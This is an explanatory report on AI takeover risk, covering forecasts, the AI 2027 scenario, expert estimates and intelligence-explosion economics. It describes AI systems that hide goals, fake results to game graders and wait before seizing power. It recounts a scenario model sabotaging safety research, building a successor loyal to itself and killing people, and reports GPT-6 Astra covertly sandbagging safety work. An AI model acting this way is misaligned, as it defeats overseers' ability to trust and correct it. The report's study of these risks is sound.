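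Conversations with chatbots are easier to study, but they provide limited evidence about society as a whole. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete first against teams of humans and AI, and only later against AI systems that act alone. An early sign of trouble might therefore be that people who use AI heavily gain influence at the expense of those who don't. Like following a doctor's advice, deferring to AI is not a bad sign in itself.

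### Forecasts of disempowerment and democratic decline

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of AI models' catastrophe forecasts, includes a question on AI-enabled human disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which announced the launch, gives probabilities for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity but none for disempowerment.

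The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports human forecasters' answers to a narrower question about democracy. The answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are currently authoritarian by the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

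| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2040 |
|---|---|
| None | About two authoritarian countries, as now |
| Rapid AI progress by 2030 | About a 25% chance of four or more |
| Rapid AI progress by 2030 | A 5% chance of five or more |

A 25% chance that two of these eight democracies become authoritarian is very high, but it applies only if AI progress is rapid. If rapid progress has a 20% chance, that case contributes 5 percentage points (0.2 × 25%) to the overall probability. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian countries said AI would make surveillance, censorship and repression easier.

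The question also measures something different from gradual disempowerment. A dictator who used AI to control the police would count, even though a human would be in charge. But a country that held fair elections while its AI-run ministries ignored the results might not count for many years.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 types of risk. On average, they gave AI-driven centralisation of power a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. They gave "loss of human agency and autonomy", the category closest to Kulveit's argument, a 5% to 10% chance with the same precautions. These figures are high for such a short period, but the survey defines catastrophe broadly. Its definition includes the collapse of democratic norms, more than a million deaths,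 or more than $100 billion in damage, which a single large cyberattack could cause.

A question in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a survey of AI researchers, comes closer to the outcome that Kulveit fears. The median answer was a 10% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, according to Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*. Because the question combines the two, an answer of 10% could come from a researcher who feared only extinction or only a slow loss of control.

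## The case for a sudden catastrophe

Some researchers think AI systems could take control soon after they become more capable than people, and that most or all of humanity could then die. They expect people to have far less time to notice and object than the years a gradual loss of control would allow. Christiano, who described the gradual version in 2019, now also warns of a sudden one. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

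### The argument in four steps

1. AI comes to do AI research. Each model helps to build the next one, so progress speeds up, though experts disagree about how much.
2. The work outruns people's ability to check it.
3. Training rewards high scores, which are not quite what the developers want, so a model may learn goals that its developers never intended.
4. A system with such goals behaves well until it is strong enough to get its way.

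The second step depends partly on numbers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario led by a former OpenAI researcher, describes a company that runs 300,000 copies of a model, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they do the work of 15 million people. Even if checking took only a tenth as long as doing the work, the company would need 1.5 million reviewers, so it would have to use weaker AI models to check the work. Computers can check mathematical proofs, but nobody has a similar test for whether a safety method will still work on a more capable model.

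For the third step, suppose a model gets one point for completing a task, gets nothing for admitting failure, and loses a point if graders catch it faking a result. If graders catch a third of the fakes and score the rest as completed tasks, faking earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point on average, so training reinforces faking. A penalty of five points would make faking unprofitable (2/3 − 5/3 = −1). But the model might then learn to fake only where graders can't catch it, and its developers would see detected fakes fall just as they would if it had become honest.

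The fourth step requires a system that can plan, but the system need not be malicious. Suppose it has a 5% chance of taking over now and a 60% chance in a year, when it will be more capable and people will trust it more. If people have a 10% chance of discovering its goals before then, waiting gives it a 54% chance (0.9 × 60%). A trustworthy system would behave equally well during that year, so people couldn't tell the two apart by good behaviour alone.

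The third step is the least certain. Training on scores might produce a system with lasting goals of its own, or only bad habits with no long-term plan. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say researchers have not agreed on which goals advanced AI would have, and they present their own account as a guess.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are much more certain. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

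Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well, so any goals it ends up with are a by-product of training and not something the developers wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar fed them. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that have no calories. The two expect AI likewise to have "weird, strange, alien preferences" that have little to do with human welfare. In their view, it would kill people because they were in its way or because it had other uses for their resources.

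Evolution is an imperfect comparison because AI developers can inspect a system's thoughts and retrain it, which evolution could not do to people when they invented sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can do this only while the system is too weak to escape, and that nobody can safely test how it will behave once it is strong enough. This is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it does not show that a stronger system would behave badly. Their near-certainty of catastrophe also requires every method of shaping an AI's goals to fail.

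### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on automating its own research:

| Date in the story | Speed of progress in AI methods (without AI help = 1) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1 to speed up its research |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 writes code better and faster than any person |
| June 2027 | 10 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute much |
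| September 2027 | About 50 | Agent-4 does AI research better than any person and hides its goals |

Agent-4 aims to succeed at tasks and treats honesty rules as obstacles. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks the team's memo to the press. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

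In the "race" ending, the committee lets Agent-4 keep working. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. *AI 2027* gives December 2027 as probably the last month when people could have kept control of their future. Officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice, and by the end of 2028 special economic zones are building a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AI systems then arrange a sham peace deal that puts a single AI in charge. In mid-2030, that AI releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone.

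In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. Researchers isolate copies of Agent-4, ask them the same questions and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable model whose written reasoning people can follow, and humans remain in control.

When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is the end of 2030, when the total reaches 50%.

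The detail also makes the exact story unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and accepts that specific claims are less likely to be true than vague ones. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the whole story has an 11% chance of coming true, though other routes could still lead to the same outcome.

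Yudkowsky and the *AI 2027* team differ most on speed. Yudkowsky has described everyone dying within seconds, with no visible struggle beforehand. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people take a few months to lose control, after a public scandal, and die more than two years later. They also differ on how certain the catastrophe is. *AI 2027* includes a slowdown ending in which people recover, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly every path to fail. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives only its author's opinion, calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". But its author thinks humanity would probably be safe if it reached 2050 without handing control to AI.

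### Why economic data might give no warning

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. AI can change GDP only after firms adopt it, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that adoption is slow. But a takeover could begin inside the company that built the system, before most firms had used it.

Kokotajlo made a similar case in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace accountants, but it might be worth the money as the secret strategist of a political faction. It might not even need to govern if it could persuade those in power that its safety training had worked, which many people would already want to believe.

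Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquests. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not speed up much until the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy. Disease and local allies contributed much to the conquests in the Americas, and it is unclear what would help AI in the same way.

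In *AI 2027*, growth speeds up and GDP is "ballooning" by December 2027. But the US government wouldn't publish its first estimate of fourth-quarter GDP until at least late January, a month after people have lost control in the story.

Christiano used to expect more warning. He thought world output would double over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. World output now grows about 3% a year, so a takeover in 2027 would come before any four-year doubling.

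Ordinary growth is therefore weak evidence that people are safe from a takeover. It isn't evidence of danger either, and because the theory is compatible with any growth figure, it has to be supported by other evidence. Christiano points to progress inside AI companies, such as the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month.

### Probabilities from individual experts

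| Person and date | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | "High risk"; about a coin flip if development runs at full speed | AI takeover within three years |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1%; significantly more without precautions | AI takeover within one year |
| Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
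| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | "Doom", with no date |

These estimates are for different events. Amodei's 25% could include disasters that most people survive, while Hubinger's 10% over a decade covers only extinction. If the risk were constant, Hubinger's estimate would be about 1% a year. Christiano's figure for the coming year is about ten times that, but it is for a takeover, which need not kill everyone. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares's.

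The one-year estimate comes from a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano also gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, which he defines as AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply that, should superintelligence arrive within the year, the chance of a takeover in that same year is more than 30%. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

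*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, said at the same lectures that superintelligence was closer than he had expected and that nobody knew how to control it. But Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as saying that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", and doubts that exchanging such numbers is a good way to start a conversation about AI risk. Forecasters can learn from questions that resolve every month, but they can't learn from a correct forecast of extinction because nobody would survive to score it.

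These experts know the technology well, but people who work on AI safety are also more likely than most to have feared a catastrophe before they joined the field. Their estimates are good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but little help in judging whether the probability is nearer 5% or 25%.

### Evidence from current models

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported a failure that resembles part of *AI 2027*. It found that the model GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when the work was presented as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had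 shown almost no gap.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which is strong evidence for the argument's second step. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

The drop is much weaker evidence that the model has dangerous goals, because it coincided with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, and some of the tasks were unpleasant, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. GPT-6 Astra may have been applying its ethical training too broadly, whereas Agent-4 sabotages safety research to protect itself. But hidden sabotage is dangerous whatever the motive, because companies plan to use AI for much of their safety research.

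Tests are also becoming less reliable. Christiano said in November that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable and others wanted training to stop. These employees have seen results that outsiders haven't, but their beliefs are not a measurement of the risk. In the *AI 2027* scenario, keeping the models private would not remove the danger, because Agent-4 does its damage without ever being released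 to the public. Anthropic also said, in response to the Axios report, that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) provides the best recent evidence against a sudden catastrophe. AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic reduced ten failures, including deception and flattering users, in small, freely available models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. If AI speeds up safety research as much as other AI research, oversight need not fall behind. However, the takeover argument is mainly about failures that nobody can measure yet, unlike those the agents worked on.

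### Whether smaller disasters would come first

Many people expect AI to cause smaller disasters before it could cause a huge one, and expect governments to respond with restrictions. After the drug thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, for example, the United States required drug makers to prove that their products worked. Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into degrees, from "deviations" that do little damage and are easily contained, through serious but containable disasters, to extinction. If events came in that order, people would have several chances to learn before extinction became a risk.

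A patient system would avoid giving such warnings, but a model that expects its developers to replace it in six months with a model that has different goals gains little by waiting. It might try something early and fail in public. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 avoids this problem by designing its own successor, which is a demanding assumption. Less capable models are also likely to fail clumsily. Some warning events therefore seem likely, and a 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face's servers, which Harford describes as powered by a language model, may already have been one.

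It is less clear that governments would respond well. Christiano thinks an AI system could recruit human allies and confuse the public about whether the AI, a company or a government was responsible. Stix and her co-authors add that without an agreed definition of loss of control, officials might miss early signs or raise false alarms that make people stop listening. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo gives the public a very clear warning, but in one ending the committee carries on anyway.

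The speed of AI progress matters most. If a new law takes six months and AI research is running at ten times its normal pace, researchers make five years' worth of progress before the law takes effect, compared with six months' worth at today's pace. A warning event could greatly reduce the risk of a takeover without eliminating it. Suppose the risk is 20% without a warning, the chance of a warning is 80%, and governments then have a 50% chance of acting in time to prevent a takeover. The overall risk falls to 12%.

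### Whether AI has the physical means

An AI system in a data centre depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair buildings, so killing everyone too early would also destroy the AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept this. In their scenario, Agent-5 avoids an open coup even in December 2027 because people could probably still switch it off, and it spends the next two years persuading them to build robots.

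This is the hardest part of the scenario to believe. If robot production reached a million a month at the end of 2028 and then doubled every year, there would be about 30 million new robots by mid-2030, less than one for every hundred workers in the world. But robots can work all night, and they would not need to feed eight billion people. *AI 2027* also forecasts that production will double faster than once a year, because the robot factories can trade with the rest of the economy.

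A takeover needs fewer machines than an extinction, because people could keep doing the physical work. In Christiano's version, which Häggström outlines in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), a group of AI agents gains control of the company that built it, copies itself outside the company, takes over internet infrastructure and then overthrows the US government. Hackers can break into computers without robots, and dictators rule without doing manual work. So the need for physical means is a good argument against Yudkowsky's sudden extinction but a much weaker one against a takeover.

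### Whether developers can fix the failures

Developers have fixed many faults in AI models and may fix those in GPT-6 Astra. Christiano expects that better graders and fixes for cheating on tasks will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a better method while they are rapidly improving, which would mean relying on them when they are hardest to check.

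More time would help, because developers could learn from each model before building the next. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on this and on researchers being able to read the model's reasoning. Thomas Larsen, another of its co-authors, helped write a July 2026 report that calls for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown". Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes him as aiming to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

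A slowdown by a few careful companies would achieve little if rivals could steal their work and continue. Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' research on AI methods. He wants developers to stop improving their training methods until their security is better. Christiano expects this to take at least months, possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

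## Whether AI research can speed itself up, and whether the economy would follow

A sudden takeover would require AI research to accelerate greatly within a few months or years. People may have very little time to react if each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, but they may have decades if each improvement takes longer than the last. Whether economic growth would keep up with AI progress is a separate question with mostly separate evidence.

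### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, and fast otherwise. He expected a slow takeoff.

Even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary, since world output now takes more than 20 years to double. In a slow takeoff, annual growth might climb from 3% to 10% and then 20%, which would give governments warning. In a fast takeoff, annual growth could still be 3% shortly before output doubled.

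The test can't classify every future, because AI might become superhuman while regulation or physical limits kept output from ever doubling in a year. People who worry mainly about loss of control therefore tend to measure takeoff by what AI can do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, for example, measures the time from AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence.

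### The condition for an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on acceleration from better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. Developers can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chip factories take years to build. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

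Software efficiency here means the amount of useful AI work a given number of chips can do. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Good ideas become harder to find, so r may well be low. Each doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

If AI does all the research, doubled efficiency also means that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling therefore takes

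2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take about 10.7 and 9.5 months. The infinite series adds up to 12 / (1 − 0.89), or about 110 months, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite after about nine years. With r = 0.7, progress continues but slows down, because each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and the first three take 12, 16 and 22 months.

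The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. He was too confident. If r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is below 1, progress slows even when research is fully automated.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds his own estimate to several published ones. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to the central estimates.

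| What researchers measured | r (range) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Total time if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 1.15 | No explosion |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 0.96 | 23 years |
| Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 0.89 | 9 years |
| Computer vision, a second estimate | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 0.87 | 7.5 years |
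| Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 0.72 | 3.6 years |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the last range excludes values below 1. Differences among values above 1 also matter, because an explosion that takes 23 years leaves time for many elections and new laws.

The first doubling might take much less than a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency, and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. On those assumptions, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

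Their 76% figure relies on the generous assumption that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that doubling the number less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If it exactly doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends more on r than on this assumption.

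All these estimates of r come from years in which computing power also grew rapidly, which probably makes them too high. Some of the best ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains only with a lot of computing power. If the supply of chips stopped growing, fewer such ideas would help. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

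Counting researchers also ignores how good they are. Tadepalli points out that the usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore splits the condition in two: AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and learn new tasks fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to human researchers slow progress. If AI only learns new tasks, a fixed number of chips has to be spread across more and more tasks.

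Tadepalli measures how fast AI learns new tasks using METR's data on its time horizon, the length of task it can complete. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. If people do half of all research work now, one doubling would leave them with 20% and the next with 8%. On this measure, AI is learning new tasks more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, but its efficiency is growing barely fast enough.

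Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and 49% produced an explosion. He warns that the 49% is not a probability. The pace of efficiency growth matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. So the 49% mainly reflects how poorly anyone has measured efficiency. The 60% figure is also uncertain, because it assumes that a task's difficulty for AI depends only on its length, and because METR's longest tasks take people about 16 hours.

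### Limits from chips, experiments and time

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher could run only a thousandth as many experiments.

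How much this matters depends on whether results from small experiments carry over to large models. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible. Better software would not help in that case, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and millions of AIs doing research could work on improving those predictions. Tadepalli's simulations leave out the chips needed for experiments, so they may well make an explosion look easier than it would be.

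Training data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Models can produce more data in programming and mathematics by generating their own attempts and checking which ones work, but in biology they would often have to wait for cells to grow.

Most models omit one limit, the time an AI system takes to build a better one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls this the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The formula for r treats improvement as continuous, but a large training run can take three months or more. Ord proves that, however much each generation improves, growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely.

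A minimum generation time would limit the acceleration in the example with r = 1.2. If each generation doubles efficiency and takes at least three months, progress accelerates for nearly seven years, until efficiency has risen about 4,000-fold and each doubling takes three months. After that, efficiency grows at a steady 16-fold a year. Ord expects roughly this pattern of acceleration and then rapid but steady growth, followed by a plateau.

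Such a limit rules out an infinite explosion but does little to ease worries about control. Ord himself points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of AI progress at the old pace.

Software efficiency must also have a limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that an intelligence explosion starting with GPT-6, which did not yet exist, could raise efficiency at most 100,000-fold, or about 17 doublings. If the process is equally likely to stall at any point along the way, the average is about eight doublings, or roughly 300-fold.

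### The AI Futures Model

The best-known attempt to combine these forces in one forecast is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. This speeds up research, but a company that can write any program instantly still has to wait for its experiments.
2. AI acquires "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The company then gets more out of each experiment.
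3. AI replaces all human researchers and improves itself until it reaches the limits of intelligence or runs short of computing power.

In the third stage, progress can accelerate without more chips if AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas run out. In some simulations, AI advances from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips.

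Lifland used the model for his own forecast. It gave a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year, and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. So although Lifland co-wrote the best-known fast scenario, he thought this step would probably take more than a year.

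The forecast dates have moved in both directions. The December 2025 model put automated coding three to five years later than its predecessor had. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a further update in 2026 moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier.

The model has 33 adjustable inputs, and its makers call many of them intuitive guesses. A METR researcher objects in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing one input can move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That input sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The simpler model has eight inputs. Kokotajlo trusts his own group's model less on the speed of takeoff than on dates, which seems right because nobody has observed a takeoff to test it against.

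### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The most direct evidence comes from AI companies and technical workers:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Study of experienced programmers, early 2025 | AI made them slower |
| Survey of technical workers, May 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive, by their own estimate |
| Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | About 4 times as productive, by their own estimate |
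| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many lines |
| Anthropic research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |

The GitHub study of AI agents showed that the number of lines of code is a poor measure of progress. People's own estimates may also be too high, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

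The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is the most striking result, but it may not speed up research much at first. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast.

Cunningham and his co-authors measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. On their assumptions, progress can accelerate without more chips or people only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

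Recent gains fall short of that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that range, their productivity rose about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. A 15% gain per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

This is good evidence that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026, but the margin is smaller than it looks. The 15% threshold assumes that r is about 1. If r is actually 1.89, the estimate for language models in the earlier table, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the recent gain would just exceed it. On the other hand, if the fourfold estimate is too high, the gain per point was smaller than 9%. Cunningham and his co-authors think that each point probably adds more than it used to, since GPT-5 helped researchers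 far more than GPT-2 did.

AI may also be starting to acquire research taste. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step is easier than leading a project. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. The July 2026 test of open-ended research also suggested that AI is weaker at whole projects than at single decisions.

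### Why economic growth might explode

In ordinary growth models, an economy can't quickly increase its number of workers. A second machine adds little if nobody is free to run it, so investment runs into diminishing returns. AI that could do every job would remove this limit, because the economy could build more workers.

Suppose each $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year after wear and tear, and the owners reinvest half of it. The stock of machines and their output both grow by 20% a year, doubling in just under four years. If AI researchers then find ways to double what each machine produces, growth rises to 40% a year. The extra output pays for more AI researchers, and growth keeps rising.

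Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind in 2023 and found that growth can become faster than exponential if AI automates both production and research. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who in 2024 gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can replace human labour broadly. Someone who gives such AI a 60% chance of being built would therefore put the chance of explosive growth by this route at only about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that regulation, physical limits or failures to control AI could prevent explosive growth.

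Economic growth could also help AI research by paying for more chips. In a 2026 paper, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek work out how such feedback loops combine. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues present, progress accelerates if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. For example, if the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the economic loops add 0.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, though neither the software loop nor the economic loops would be enough alone.

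The feedback loops through the economy are much slower because they depend on building power stations and chip factories. Voters can also block construction, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A software explosion could therefore be over before these loops had much effect, but they make a slower acceleration more likely if the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion.

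### The bottleneck argument

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth depends on the essential tasks that improve most slowly. The limit on programmers' output is one example. In general, if people do a share h of the work in some process and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

times as fast.

| Share of work that stays human | AI makes the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times | Infinitely fast |
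|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people must still do 10% of the work and can't do it any faster, the whole process speeds up at most tenfold, even if AI does the rest instantly. As the automated work gets faster and cheaper, nearly all the time and money goes to the human work. Ruan (2026) notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a 2026 paper by Charles Jones contrasts explosive growth with a future in which such bottlenecks limit growth.

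The argument is a good reason not to infer an economic boom from a few spectacular AI abilities, but it limits how far output can rise, not how fast. An economy that became ten times as large in ten years and then stopped growing would have grown by 26% a year over that decade, far faster than any large economy ever has. The same rise over 30 years would be 8% a year.

The limit also assumes that more machine work can't make up for scarce human work. In research it sometimes can, because a company without enough good human judgement could test many more ideas instead. In Tadepalli's formula, if people do only 10% of the tasks and machine work is unlimited, research speeds up by a factor of 10^(1 / (1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily one kind of work replaces another. The factor is 10 when σ is 0 and about 370 when σ is 0.61, his central assumption. Published estimates of σ for AI research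 cover nearly the whole range from no substitution to easy substitution, so the tenfold limit could be far too low.

The human share can also shrink. Each time it halves, the limit doubles, so growth could keep accelerating as long as AI kept taking over the remaining tasks. Davidson and his co-authors find that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion even if some tasks were never automated. Acemoglu's very low estimate assumes that most work stays out of AI's reach for at least a decade.

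Bottlenecks are probably much weaker in AI research than in the rest of the economy. AI research happens almost entirely on computers and often produces a clear score within hours, while a hospital has to examine patients and a builder has to wait for concrete to set. Cunningham and his co-authors therefore expect AI to accelerate first in narrow areas where computers can check the results, such as programming and mathematics. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 fit this expectation well.

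In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These executives know their own firms, but few can know how capable AI will be in 2029.

### What would settle the question

| What to watch | If an explosion is coming | If bottlenecks dominate |
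|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency when a company adds few chips | Keeps doubling as fast or faster | Slows along with the supply of chips |
| Research productivity gained per point on the Epoch index | Rises above about 15% | Stays near 9% or falls |
| Time from one generation of models to the next | Shrinks from months to weeks | Stays at three months or more |
| Discoveries outside computing | Grow with computing power | Grow with the number of scientists |
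| Spending on work that only people can do | Falls as a share of the economy | Rises as everything else gets cheaper |

The first three observations concern AI research, and the last two concern the wider economy. If the first three showed an explosion but the last two did not, AI would be improving very fast inside companies while ordinary life changed slowly, and GDP would give little warning of a takeover.

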